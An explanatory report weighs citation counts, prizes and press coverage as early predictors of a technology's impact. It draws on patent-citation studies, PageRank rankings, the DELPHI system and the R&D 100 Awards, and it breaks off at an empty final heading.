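# Do prizes, citations or media attention better predict a technology's eventual impact?

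## What is being predicted and how a signal is tested

Technology forecasting is the practice of judging, while a technology is still young, how much it will matter later. Governments use these forecasts to allocate research money and draft regulation, and investors use them to choose investments. Forecasters rely on early signals, which are things they can observe in a technology's first years that may indicate its later importance. Three common signals are how often later papers and patents cite the work behind the technology, which prizes that work wins, and how much the press writes about it. Forecasters often use these signals together. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) cites a 2011 study that tracked technologies by their combined counts of scientific articles, patents and newspaper items.

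A technology's eventual impact does not exist yet when a forecaster needs to predict it, so comparing the three signals takes more than checking which one was right about old technologies. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) makes this part of its definition of an emerging technology, which is radically new, grows fast, stays recognizable as one thing over time, and could have a large impact that is still in the future and therefore uncertain.

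That uncertainty remains even after a technology has been shown to work. The economist Nathan Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that people have repeatedly failed to foresee the impact of working inventions. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers were of little use to a telephone company without optical fibre. After engineers combined the two, capacity rose from 138 simultaneous conversations on the best transatlantic cable of 1966 to nearly 1.5 million on the fibre cables of the early 1990s. To predict this in the laser's first years, a signal would have had to reflect improvements and companion inventions that nobody had yet made.

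### Counting the signals

Forecasters count forward citations, the formal references that a paper or patent receives from later papers or patents. The counts are extremely lopsided. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) describes stacking the first pages of all 58 million papers in the Science Citation Index. The pile would reach nearly to the top of Kilimanjaro. Uncited papers would make up almost half of it, and papers with at least 1,000 citations only the last metre and a half.

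Raw citation counts also can't be compared directly across fields. By 2012, papers published in 2004 on biomaterials had averaged 23 citations, while those on the characterization and testing of materials had averaged fewer than five. A count of 23 is therefore ordinary in the first specialty but outstanding in the second. The usual remedy is to divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, which makes the distributions for different fields nearly identical. Even then, citations that criticize the earlier work or mention it only in passing count as much as those that build on it. In patents, attorneys and examiners also add citations, so not all of them come from the inventors.

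A technology may also rest on hundreds of papers, so researchers must decide which ones belong to it. They often search for a keyword, and the result depends heavily on the keyword they choose. Rotolo and colleagues warn that labels such as "nanotechnology" or "synthetic biology" group together technologies with different technical difficulties, developers and uses.

Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* separates recognition prizes, which reward a past achievement, from inducement prizes, which promise a reward to whoever solves a set problem. The Nobel Prizes are recognition prizes, while the British Parliament's 1714 offer of £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea was an inducement prize. Only recognition prizes count as a signal here, because their judges assess the importance of finished work. An inducement prize mainly shows what the sponsor wanted.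 In 1992, for example, 24 American utilities pooled $30 million for a refrigerator that used at least 25% less energy than the rules allowed. Whirlpool won the contest and put the refrigerator on sale, but energy prices fell, no large market formed, and the company eventually dropped it.

Even among recognition prizes, "won a prize" is a loose test. Windham cites an estimate by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman that North America alone had some 3,000 science prizes by 1992, five times as many as twenty years earlier. Unless a forecaster chooses which prizes count before looking at the outcomes, nearly any success will turn out to have won something. Recognition also comes after the achievement, which can leave little lead time (the time between when a forecaster can see the signal and when the impact is plain).

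Researchers usually measure press coverage by counting the articles that mention a name or a paper. Denrell and Kovács (2015), who used such counts in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, acknowledged that firms may keep using an established practice long after journalists stop writing about it. Counts also depend on when researchers make them. *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow* (2023) followed research papers for years and found that between 15.3% and 23.3% of them, depending on the year of publication, received at least one news mention. For papers published in 2008, the share in the news grew about fivefold between their fifth and thirteenth years, although improved tracking probably explains part of the rise. Coverage that appears so late cannot inform decisions made in a paper's first few years. Newspapers both reflect hype about a technology and add to it, as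 Vicsek et al. (2026) note in *Disappointment or hype*, an analysis of 208 American newspaper articles on AI.

### Five meanings of impact

"Impact" can mean that other scientists use the work or that later inventors build on it. It can mean private value, which is the profit the technology brings its owner, or social value, which adds everyone else's benefits and subtracts the harms. It can also mean how many industries and households adopt the technology and change what they do because of it.

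The laser shows how far these can diverge. Einstein had worked out the underlying physics in 1916, so in Rosenberg's account a historian of science could say there was "nothing new" in the device some 45 years later, even though it earned a Nobel Prize. Inventors used it in compact disc players and printers. Surgeons used it to repair detached retinas, which had a social benefit much larger than any fee. It also spread to textile cutting, metallurgy and telecommunications. A forecaster in 1960 might have been right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

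Each meaning also has its own measure, and researchers tend to use whichever one they can get. For private value, Wang and Barabási report a survey that asked patent owners, twenty years after the invention, what price they should have demanded for the patent had they known how it would turn out. A small share of patents earns most of the returns, so averages from such surveys need careful interpretation. For social value, there is no comparable owner to ask.

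How long a technology is given to have an impact matters as much as how that impact is measured. One definition that Rotolo and colleagues collected sets a horizon of roughly 15 years for a technology's economic influence. Aspirin had been in use for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks. If the horizon is short enough, almost any slow technology counts as a failure, and every signal that predicted its success counts as wrong.

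### Recall, precision and the base rate

Once a forecaster has chosen the signal, the kind of impact and the time horizon, the test is arithmetic. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 new technologies go on to have that impact, and a signal such as an unusually high citation count in the first three years flags 110 of the 1,000.

| Invented example | Comes to matter | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
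| Signal present | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Signal absent | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates that eventually have large impact (20 in 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of these winners that the signal flagged (12 of 20, or 60%). Precision is the share of flagged technologies that became winners (12 of 110, or 11%). Supporters and critics of the signal can both be right, because it caught most of the winners but was wrong about eight in nine of the technologies it flagged.

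The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, which neither figure gives alone. It is the share of winners (technologies that later matter) with the signal, divided by the share of other technologies with it. Here the signal appears in 12 of 20 winners (60%) and 98 of 980 others (10%), so the ratio is 6. A signal with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, since it would be equally common in both groups.

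The likelihood ratio is useful because it plugs directly into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of cases for an outcome against the number of cases without it:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

This follows from the table. Of the flagged technologies, 12 are winners (60% of 20) and 98 are not (10% of 980). The odds of a winner are therefore 12 to 98, which equals (20/980) × (60%/10%), or the prior odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by 6. The resulting odds of 6 to 49 correspond to a probability of 6/55, about 11%, the same as the precision.

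A missing signal is also evidence, though weak here. It lowers the chance that a technology will matter from 2% to about 0.9%, because eight of the 890 unflagged technologies came to matter.

Precision depends on the pool as well as on the signal. If the likelihood ratio is still 6 but one technology in ten in the pool comes to matter, perhaps because experts have already weeded out the weak ones, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the odds after the signal are 6 to 9, and the precision is 40%. In a pool where only one in 500 matters, the same signal has a precision of 1.2%. Two studies can therefore report very different success rates for an equally informative signal, and comparing a prize that judges award from a shortlist with a citation count over an entire field is unfair unless the analyst adjusts for the difference in pools.

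No single number shows which signal is better, because that depends on how the signal will be used. Suppose that a demanding prize goes to four of the 20 winners and to only one of the other 980. Its precision is 80% and its likelihood ratio is 196, far above that of the citation count, but it misses the other 16 winners. An investor with money for five projects would prefer the prize, while a regulator worried about being caught unprepared would probably want the citation count despite its false alarms.

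Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios when they have several signals, but only if the signals are independent among winners and among losers. Take the citation count with its ratio of 6 and press coverage with a ratio of 3. Multiplying gives 18, which raises the chance from 2% to 27%. If journalists wrote about the technology only because they had noticed the citations, however, their coverage adds nothing and the right answer is still 11%. (There is also the possibility that attention helps to cause the impact, which would change what a high ratio means.)

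### The failures that were in the news too

The popular argument that every great invention was in the news does not show how well press coverage predicts impact. Even if it is true, so that recall is 100%, the table's column for technologies that did not come to matter is still blank. If the press covered 49 of those 980 technologies, coverage has a likelihood ratio of 20 and a precision of 29%. If it covered 490, the ratio is 2 and the precision about 4%. If it covered all 980, the ratio is 1 and coverage is uninformative. Studying more great inventions cannot distinguish between these cases, because their history is the same in all three.

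Failures that were in the news are easy to find. Genetic Literacy Project's *Breakthrough disruptive technology ‘flops’* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, describes some of the flops from that magazine's own lists of breakthrough technologies. They include social TV, from the 2010 list, which was meant to let friends in different places chat while watching live programmes, and the DNA app store, from the 2016 list.

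Choosing cases because their outcomes are already known is hindsight selection, and it can make a signal look better or worse than it is. Rosenberg's examples make press coverage look worse. The *New York Times* reported the invention of the transistor in a small item on its inside pages, within a regular column on radio, and suggested only that the device might improve hearing aids. Rosenberg acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal and that he picked the cases to include many of the century's most important innovations. He also says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Newspapers presumably gave most of those failures little attention too, and were right to do so.

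The distortion also affects statistical work. Denrell and Kovács simulated how ideas gain and lose popularity, then estimated the causes of popularity twice, once from all the simulated ideas and once from only those that had been popular at some point. In the selected sample, a recent rise in popularity seemed to cause further rises even when the simulation included no such effect. They then checked the result on the 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006. About 63% of the words were mentioned only once, and only 3.3%, the group from which a study of famous fads draws all its cases, reached ten mentions in a year.

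They deliberately kept misspellings in their list, arguing that nobody can decide afterwards, without bias, which words had a chance of catching on. This problem is harder for technologies. The base rate depends on whether the candidates are all patents, all funded start-ups or all ideas that reached a prototype, and the ones that failed earliest leave the fewest records.

Researchers can address the problem of missing failures by seeking them out. When Christopher Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex began Project SAPPHO, a study of industrial innovation, they found almost no earlier research on failures. They matched each commercial success with a failure aimed at the same market, completing 29 pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments (Freeman, 1971, *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*). Only a few of their 201 measures separated the two groups. Both groups ran organized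 research, took out patents and made forecasts, so someone studying only the successes could easily have concluded that patenting leads to success. But the successful innovators understood their users' needs much better.

Matched pairs are a good way to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the researchers set it at one half. The invented signal from the table, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, would have a precision of 86% in such a sample, compared with 11% in the original pool of 1,000.

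The alternative is to pick a past date, list the candidates and track what happens to them. *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) did this for 5,923 scientific terms. The system was given articles only up to 2003 and predicted each term's prominence in each of the following four years. The paper defined impact as growth in the number of articles in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that mention the term. If r is the average yearly count up to 2003, weighted toward recent years, and f is the same average up to the forecast year, the score is (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f), or zero if f is smaller than r or than 1. A term that goes from 2 articles to 8 scores 0.66, while one that goes from 100 to 110 scores only 0.09, so the measure favors new terms over established ones.

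This is a much fairer test than a collection of anecdotes, because terms that faded count against the system. But it measures impact only by mentions in three journals, at most four years ahead, although the paper's introduction discusses technologies that change society. The study also drew its terms from articles published up to 2007, a period that includes the forecast years, and dropped the rarest ones. The paper concedes that a rare term might emerge years later, in which case the data could not show whether anyone had predicted it.

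## The case for citations

Companies pay for research because they expect a profit, so a company that builds on an earlier patent and cites it in a new one has spent money on the belief that the earlier invention was valuable. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) make this argument in *Market value and patent citations*. They add that a citation identifies knowledge the new patent cannot claim, and that the examiner, not the inventor, makes the final decision on which citations to include. Patents also continue to be cited for decades, long after engineers and buyers have found out whether an invention works and sells, so a patent that is still being cited has probably proved valuable.

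Trajtenberg (1990) argues in *A Penny for Your Quotes* that most innovation consists of small improvements, but that an occasional breakthrough opens a new line of work, and later patents in that line cite the one that opened it. If so, forward citations roughly measure how much later invention a breakthrough set off.

### Citations and the value of inventions

Trajtenberg tested the idea on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. The British firm EMI developed them in the early 1970s, and about twenty other firms soon followed. Trajtenberg collected all 456 American patents granted in the field through 1986.

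To check citations against social value, he needed a measure of value that owed nothing to patents. He gathered the price and features of every scanner on the American market, along with more than 2,000 purchases by hospitals, and estimated from the hospitals' choices how much each feature was worth to them. The value of a year's innovation was what buyers gained by choosing from that year's scanners instead of the previous year's. (The manufacturers as a group made no net profit over the period, so nearly all the gain went to buyers.)

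He then counted patents in two ways. The plain count gives every patent a weight of one, and the weighted count gives each patent a weight of 1 + C, where C is the number of later CT patents that cite it. When patents were matched to innovations three months later, the plain count of manufacturers' patents had a correlation of only 0.13 with buyers' total gains, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weighted count had a correlation of 0.76. Plain counts did measure research effort, with a correlation of up to 0.93 with research spending.

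Inventors applied for 21 CT patents in 1974 and 115 in 1977. But Trajtenberg estimates that the 1974 innovations were worth about $6.9 billion to present and future buyers, and the 1977 innovations only about $1 billion (in 1982 dollars). Weighting the patents by citations is a large improvement, cutting 1977's lead from more than five to one to about 1.3 to one, but it still puts 1977 ahead.

The study covers one technology and ten yearly observations, so its correlation of 0.76 is less secure than it looks. Older patents also have more time to collect citations, but Trajtenberg tested statistically whether age alone could explain the pattern and rejected that by a wide margin. The result may not hold in fields other than CT scanners. His 1987 draft, *Patents, Citations and Innovations*, mentions a study of chemical products by the economist Marvin Lieberman, in which patent counts weighted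 by citations had no significant relationship with price changes. Lieberman attributed this to the nature of process innovation in those industries.

Another way to measure a patent's value is to ask its owner. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) used owners' estimates of the value of 964 inventions made in the United States and Germany. The owners had paid German renewal fees on all of them until the patents expired at full term in 1995. These fees rise steeply with a patent's age, so few owners pay them to the end unless the patent is still valuable. Full-term patents had significantly more citations than patents that had been allowed to lapse. Among the full-term patents, those that owners valued more highly also had more citations. In the 1997 working paper behind the article, a single American citation implied more than $1 million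 of value on average among the most heavily cited patents, though the relationship had "considerable noise".

Hall and colleagues moved from single inventions to whole companies. They matched over half a million patents to 4,864 American manufacturing firms with publicly traded shares, and asked what made investors value some of these firms more than others. Their yardstick was Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the book value of its physical assets. In simplified form, their equation was

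log q = constant for the year + log(1 + γ₁ × R&D/assets + γ₂ × patents/R&D + γ₃ × citations/patents)

Research spending shows how much effort a firm is making, patents per research dollar show how often that effort succeeds, and citations per patent show how much the successes matter. The γ terms are the weights on these three ratios, estimated from the data.

Firms with one more citation per patent had a market value about 3% higher. Most of this difference came from firms with highly cited patents. Among firms with similar research spending and patenting, those whose patents averaged five or six citations were worth no more than those averaging fewer than five, but the premium was 10% at seven to ten citations, 35% at 11 to 20, and 54% above 20. The relationship was over 50% stronger than average in drugs and medical instruments, but weak in computers and communications, where firms often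 hold patents mainly to trade licences with one another.

These studies are good evidence that citations eventually correlate with value, but much weaker evidence that forecasters can use them early, because they all counted citations accumulated over many years. Hall and colleagues split each firm's total citations into the part predictable from its past citations and the part that was not. The unpredictable part had about four times as much weight in market value as the predictable part, so investors already knew things about these inventions that nobody could have worked out from the citation record at the time. Hall and colleagues write that citation analysis will "never be usable" for judging very recent innovations.

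### Averages and single patents

The figures above mostly compare groups, and predicting the impact of a single technology is harder. *Citations or dollars?* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 2.5 million American patents granted between 1926 and 2017 to 7,440 companies listed on the US stock market. It compares each patent's citations with its estimated value, based on how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued. The correlation was 0.09 for individual patents, but 0.88 for the averages of 100 groups sorted by citation count.

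Both numbers describe the same data. Each group contains roughly 25,000 patents, so the quirks of individual patents average out and the trend shows. Citations are therefore far more reliable for an investor who buys thousands of patents than for one who buys a single patent.

Surveys of patent owners give similar results. *The Value of European Patents*, a study of a large European survey, found that the average patent was worth more than €3 million, the median about a tenth of that, and the most common value only a few thousand euros. Citations explained as much of the variation in value as three other indicators combined (the number of references, of claims, and of countries in which the owner sought protection). But all four together explained just 2.7% of it, so citations can be the best of the four indicators and still be a very weak guide to any one patent's value.

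### Early citations to scientific papers

*Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, Harhoff and colleagues, 2019) provides the best large-scale evidence that citations can be informative early. It links 4.8 million patent families (sets of patents that protect one invention in different countries) to the 43 million scientific papers in the Web of Science database from 1980 onward. About 0.9 million of these families referred to at least one paper. The researchers counted the citations each paper received from other papers in its first three years. This window is so short that a patent that later became famous could hardly have raised the count.

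Inventors are more likely to use highly cited papers. Patents almost never referred to papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking, but they referred to about 40% of those in the top 1% and about 80% of those in the top 0.01%. Since patents referred to only 2.2 million of the 43 million papers, the base rate is about 5%, and a place in the top 1% has a likelihood ratio of about 12. Recall is low, however. Patents referred to about 170,000 of the roughly 430,000 papers in the top 1%, but these make up only about 8% of all the papers they referred to.

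Poege and colleagues also ranked patents by the citation count of the most cited paper each one referred to, then compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth, adjusting for technology field and year.

| Measure of a patent's value | No scientific reference | Bottom 10% by paper citations | Top 10% by paper citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations from US patents in five years | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
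| Value implied by share prices (index) | 13.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Value in a survey of inventors (index) | 11.9 | 8.3 | 24.5 |

The patents built on the most cited science received twice as many citations as those built on the least cited. Patents that relied on little-cited papers did no better than patents that cited no papers at all. Because this comparison uses citations to measure both the science and the patents, it could make the link look stronger than it is, but the two money measures, share prices and a survey, also favor patents built on highly cited science. The gap is about a third for share prices and about threefold in the survey, although the survey result rests on only 227 patents in the top group and 349 in the bottom one.

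Differences between patent applicants account for about a third of the correlation, and controls for features of the patent itself, such as the number of inventors and references, account for about half. Poege and colleagues call their results descriptive. They doubt that companies look up citation counts before investing. They think it more likely that industrial researchers search the literature with their own criteria and end up choosing many of the papers that scientists also rate highly. If they are right, early citations are useful as a summary of judgments that experts have already made.

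### Finding 112 historic patents among 6.2 million

The hardest published test of citations as an early signal is *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2017), which measures how soon the citation network would have revealed inventions that changed society. It uses 6,237,625 American patents issued between 1926 and 2010 and the almost 46 million citations among them. The inventions come from a list by Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, who consulted engineers, scientists, historians, textbooks and magazines to select 175 patents that started historically significant lines of technology, from the toothbrush to the Game Boy. The paper uses the 112 that remained after design patents and those outside the period were removed.

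Mariani and colleagues compared plain citation counts with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. PageRank gives a citation more weight if it comes from a patent that is itself important. To see how it works, imagine a reader who opens a patent at random. With probability α, the reader picks one of its references at random and opens that patent next. Otherwise the reader jumps to a patent chosen at random from the whole collection. A patent's PageRank is the share of time the reader would spend on it in the long run. For patent i,

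p(i) = α × [sum of p(j)/k(j) over the patents j that cite i] + α × [sum of p(j)/N over the patents j that have no references] + (1 − α)/N

Here k(j) is the number of references in patent j, and N is the number of patents. The first term is the score that patent i receives from the patents citing it, each of which divides its score equally among its references. The second covers patents with no references, where the reader must jump. The third is the reader's ordinary random jump. Mariani and colleagues set α to 0.5, the usual choice for citation networks. They gave every patent a starting score of 1/N and recalculated until the scores stopped changing.

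For example, patent 4,237,224, issued in December 1980, covers a basic method of gene splicing. It cites only one earlier patent, on bacteria that carry several plasmids (small rings of DNA). The bacteria patent therefore receives half of the gene-splicing patent's score, and that share makes up about 96% of the bacteria patent's own score. The bacteria patent ranks sixth among all 6.2 million patents, although it has only 16 citations. The example also shows the method's weakness, because the bacteria patent itself cites only a patent on a way of producing ketoglutaric acid, which ranks 38th because of that single citation.

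Both PageRank and plain counts are biased against young patents, which have had little time to attract citations. To correct for this, Mariani and colleagues compared each patent with the 15,000 issued closest to it in time. If s is the patent's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group, the rescaled score is

R = (s − μ)/σ

Suppose a new patent has three citations, while patents of the same age average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its rescaled score is 5. An old patent has 20 citations, while patents of its age average 10 with a standard deviation of 8, so its score is only 1.25. The new patent ranks higher because it stands out more from patents of its own age.

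They then recomputed the rankings every six months, using only the patents issued by that date, and followed the 77 historic patents that were at least 20 years old by the end of the data. For each patent, they divided its rank under a given measure by its best rank under any of the four measures (citation counts and PageRank, each with and without rescaling), so a measure that always gave the best rank would average 1. One year after issue, ordinary PageRank averaged 20.8 and rescaled PageRank averaged 1.6. Rescaling stopped making a difference after 12 years for PageRank and after seven for citation counts.

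The gene-splicing patent ranks 2nd by rescaled PageRank but 1,181st by raw citation count, a ratio of about 590. Averages of ratios are sensitive to such extreme cases, so Mariani and colleagues recalculated the averages for the complete data without this patent and one other outlier.

| Measure | Rank of the gene-splicing patent | Average ranking ratio without the two outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
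| PageRank | 3rd | 4.2 |
| Rescaled PageRank | 2nd | 6.1 |
| Citation count | 1,181st | 8.1 |
| Rescaled citation count | 1,079th | 10.0 |

The network measures still do better than citation counts, but by a much smaller margin. Their advantage seems to come from who cites whom. When Mariani and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, while keeping the number each patent received in each period, PageRank no longer did better than counting.

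### How many of the flagged patents matter?

The ranking ratio compares the measures only with one another, so a measure can beat its rivals at one year and still be of little use, as rescaled PageRank was. One year after issue, it placed only about 1% of the historic patents in the top 1% of all patents. Random selection would do as well on average, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. (Elsewhere the paper uses a cut-off of 0.5%, which would make the ratio about 2, still very weak.) Rescaling improves on methods that almost always miss new patents, but after one year patents have hardly any citations for it to work with.

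The main reason is that patents collect citations slowly. Among patents that ever received three citations, the average wait for the third was 24.9 years. The average was 9.6 years for historic patents, 3.6 years for physics papers, and one year for milestone physics papers. In earlier work on physics, rescaled PageRank placed more than 30% of milestone papers in the top 0.5% within a year of publication. Forecasters should therefore read the papers behind a technology before its patents, where such papers exist.

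Waiting solves only part of the problem, because historic patents are rare. Strumsky and Lobo's list has 112 among 6,237,625 patents, or about one in 56,000. Suppose a measure ranked all 112 in its top 0.5%, which is about 31,000 patents. Its recall would be 100% and its likelihood ratio about 200, far better than any real signal in this report so far, but its precision would be less than 0.4%. The true precision would be higher, because Strumsky and Lobo did not try to list every patent that mattered. Even if there were ten times as many historic patents and the measure caught them all, more than 96% of the patents it flagged would not be historic.

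Rescaling also produces some false positives. Four of the top 15 patents by rescaled PageRank, including one for an animal training system, were issued in 2010, the last year of the data, and had one citation each. Hardly any patents of similar age had been cited yet, so a single citation was enough to rank them highly.

### Early warning in biotechnology

Weis and Jacobson (2021) tried to do better by using papers and many more features. Their system DELPHI, described in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, learned from the literature of 42 biotechnology-related journals between 1980 and 2019. Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* reports that the data covered almost 1.7 million papers, with 29 features for each, including its authors, journal, citations and place in research networks. Weis and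 Jacobson used DELPHI to predict which papers would be in the top 5% five years after publication, ranked by network position with the same kind of age correction that Mariani and colleagues used. Papers in this top 5% account for about 35% of total impact by that measure.

In a blinded test on past research, a machine-learning system identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reports that the system found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would have missed. It identified some of these within a year of publication. Weis explained that when two papers have equal citation counts, one that is spreading to new fields is much more likely to matter than one that is circulating within a small group.

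A recall of 95% is impressive, but it comes from 20 technologies that people already knew to be important. Its value also depends on how many papers DELPHI flags. If DELPHI flags about as many papers as its target contains, that is 5% of 1.7 million, or 85,000. Even if the field had 1,000 seminal papers and DELPHI caught 950 of them, only about one flagged paper in 90 would be seminal. That could still be very useful to a funder narrowing a search, but it would not help much in deciding whether a particular paper will change medicine.

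DELPHI also predicts a narrower kind of impact than the word "biotechnologies" suggests. It was trained to predict a paper's later position in the scientific network, so it mostly uses early scientific attention to predict later scientific attention. Its inputs include a paper's authors and journal, so it may have partly learned to recognize prestige. Weis himself warned that the model must not come to rely only on things like an author's citation record or institution.

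Weis and Jacobson also made predictions before the outcomes were known. They trained a version of DELPHI on data up to 2017 and published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that it expected to have high impact. By 2019 the papers' citation counts ranged from 24, for a paper on how an influenza virus evades antibodies, to 1,040, for a method for combining data from single cells, so the system was clearly not just picking the most cited papers. But most of the list came from a handful of leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where a well-informed reader would probably have looked anyway.

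### Objections to citations

Some papers attract almost no citations for years and then suddenly become important. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. In 2015, Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues studied them with a measure that combines how long a paper goes with few citations and how sharply its citations then rise. They concluded that delayed recognition is one end of a continuous range rather than a rare exception, and found many papers that had gained recognition outside the discipline they were published in. Any signal based on a paper's first few years will miss sleeping beauties.

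Defenders of citations can fairly reply that sleeping beauties reduce recall without making a high early count any less informative, and Mariani and colleagues found that historic patents usually attract their first citations sooner than ordinary ones. But late recognition affects far more than a few unusual patents. If a historic patent takes almost ten years on average to receive three citations, then most have few citations for much of the period in which a forecast would be useful. A low count in a patent's first years is therefore not evidence that it will fail.

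Citations sometimes capture what other signals miss. Xu and colleagues found a minority of firms whose early patents drew little reaction from the stock market but which later produced very valuable ones. For those firms, citations to the early patents were a much better guide than share prices, although share prices were better for firms in general.

Another objection concerns the most valuable patents. David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and Jillian Grennan used records of the revenue that individual patents earned and found that citations rise with value up to a point and then fall, so the most valuable patents have fewer citations than those in the middle. They suggest that some patents are valuable because they keep competitors out of an area, which discourages the follow-on inventions that would have cited them. If this pattern holds generally, it is a serious problem, since the most valuable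 patents account for most of the money and a citation threshold would tend to leave them out.

Other results conflict with the inverted U that Abrams and colleagues found. The most cited patents in the survey by Harhoff and colleagues were very valuable, and the firms with the largest premium in the study by Hall and colleagues had the most citations per patent. Trajtenberg found that his weighted counts fitted buyers' gains best when each extra citation counted for slightly more than the one before. But the studies measured different things. Abrams and colleagues looked at the revenue of patents held by companies that mainly license them, Harhoff and colleagues asked owners for their own estimates, and Trajtenberg measured benefits to buyers. A patent that blocks competitors can be worth a lot to its owner and little to everyone else, so the inverted U is probably more of a problem for predicting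 private value than for predicting influence on later inventions.

The meaning of a citation may also have changed. Hall and colleagues describe a survey that asked inventors about the earlier patents that theirs cited. About a quarter of the citations reflected a strong connection, but as many as half did not seem to involve any flow of knowledge. Jeffrey Kuhn, Kenneth Younge and Alan Marco later found that a small minority of patent applications had come to generate a large majority of all citations, and that citing and cited patents had become less similar technologically. When a lawyer attaches hundreds of references to be on the safe side, they are not evidence that the inventor built on hundreds of earlier ideas.

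Comparing patents only with others of the same age corrects for growth in the number of citations, but not for changes in what a citation means. PageRank helps a little more because each patent divides its score among its references, so one that cites 500 others passes very little to each. But the strongest evidence linking patent citations to value comes from a time when inventors and their lawyers cited more sparingly. Trajtenberg's scanner patents date from 1972 to 1982, and the main estimates by Hall and colleagues cover 1979 to 1988. This evidence may overstate how strongly a citation on a patent issued today signals value. Some inventors also rely on secrecy and never file a patent, so patent citation counts miss their work, including some award-winning inventions.

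## The case for prizes

The main argument for prizes as an early signal is that expert juries can recognize quality that citation counts miss. A jury can examine a technology itself, judge how well it works and compare it with what people already use, even if its makers have kept their methods secret and left no papers or patents to cite.

Juries also have a reason to choose carefully. In *The "Missing Nobels"*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) argue that prize-givers damage their reputations if they choose badly, so a prize can carry information that citation counts lack. They screened about 2,700 international science prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. In their data, winners of the Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science) are rarely among the 1% most cited researchers in their fields. Citing Tian and colleagues, they say that winners stand out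 for combining ideas in unusual ways rather than for how much they publish.

This shows that juries and citation counts often disagree, but not that the juries are right. It also compares whole careers, and a researcher can found a field with one paper and write little else that gets cited. For many other prizes, the two signals mostly agree. Fifty-five prizes met one of the list's criteria, that more than half of a prize's recent winners be in the top 1%. A forecaster who has already looked at citations learns less from a prize of this kind.

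### Products that patents miss

The R&D 100 Awards are a better test, because their judges assess finished products, with or without a patent or paper. An American magazine for industrial researchers, now called *Research and Development*, has given the awards to about 100 new products a year since 1963. According to *Reassessing patent propensity* (Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues, 2013), companies, universities and government laboratories enter their own products, which must have first become available for sale or licensing in the previous calendar year. The magazine's editor picks a jury of professors, industrial researchers and consultants, who judge whether a product is a major technical breakthrough and how it performs against its rivals.

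Every entrant has to submit a table comparing its product with competing ones on all the crucial factors, including those on which it loses. The rules ask for leaps in performance, preferably by orders of magnitude, and they favor products with broad uses over those that help a few specialists. Winners get a plaque and no money, which Fontana and colleagues think leaves little incentive to influence the jury. (A company can presumably still use the award in its advertising.)

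The winners include the cash machine (1973), the fax machine (1975), the liquid crystal display (1980) and the cancer drug Taxol (1993), but these examples too were selected in hindsight. Fontana and colleagues name 12 such winners from 1963 to 1998, when the magazine honored roughly 3,600 products, and even those 12 include the flashcube and Kodak's Photo CD, which hardly anyone uses today. Because the 12 are only examples, we can't use them to estimate the award's precision. Fontana and colleagues also had no information on the entrants that lost, so nobody can calculate the award's likelihood ratio.

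The records do show how much important technology goes unpatented. Fontana and colleagues took all 2,802 winners from 1977 to 2004 and searched for matching American patents granted within three years of the award. They compared the names of inventors and organizations, and checked each patent's title and abstract against the magazine's description of the product. They counted a product as patented even if only one component had a patent, and they also counted doubtful matches.

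They still found patents for only 269 of the winners, slightly under 10%. The share was about 13% for products that companies had developed without outside partners, and under 3% for products developed without any company. Applicants from Asia, most of them Japanese companies, had patents on about 25% of their winning products, compared with 8% for American applicants.

If these figures are right, even a perfect measure based on patent citations would have missed at least nine in ten of the winners. Citations to papers would have caught some of them, since universities often publish inventions they don't patent. But many of the unpatented winners came from companies, which have less reason to publish.

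The true share of patented winners is probably higher than 10%, because the search missed patents granted outside the seven-year window and some product descriptions had too little detail to identify a patent. Fontana and colleagues' estimate is lower than any of the earlier ones they collected. In one survey from the early 1990s, large American firms reported applying for patents on about 49% of their product innovations. About 11% of the British inventions at London's Crystal Palace exhibition in 1851 had patents, but about 60% of exhibitors at a similar fair in New York two years later showed patented inventions. Even if the survey's 49% applied to the R&D 100 winners, patent citations would miss about half of them.

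The economist F. M. Scherer noticed that the award's winners included few weapon systems and few drugs, although the defense and drug industries spend heavily on research. Organizations choose whether to enter, so a technology may lack an award only because nobody entered it.

### Do the judges choose better inventions?

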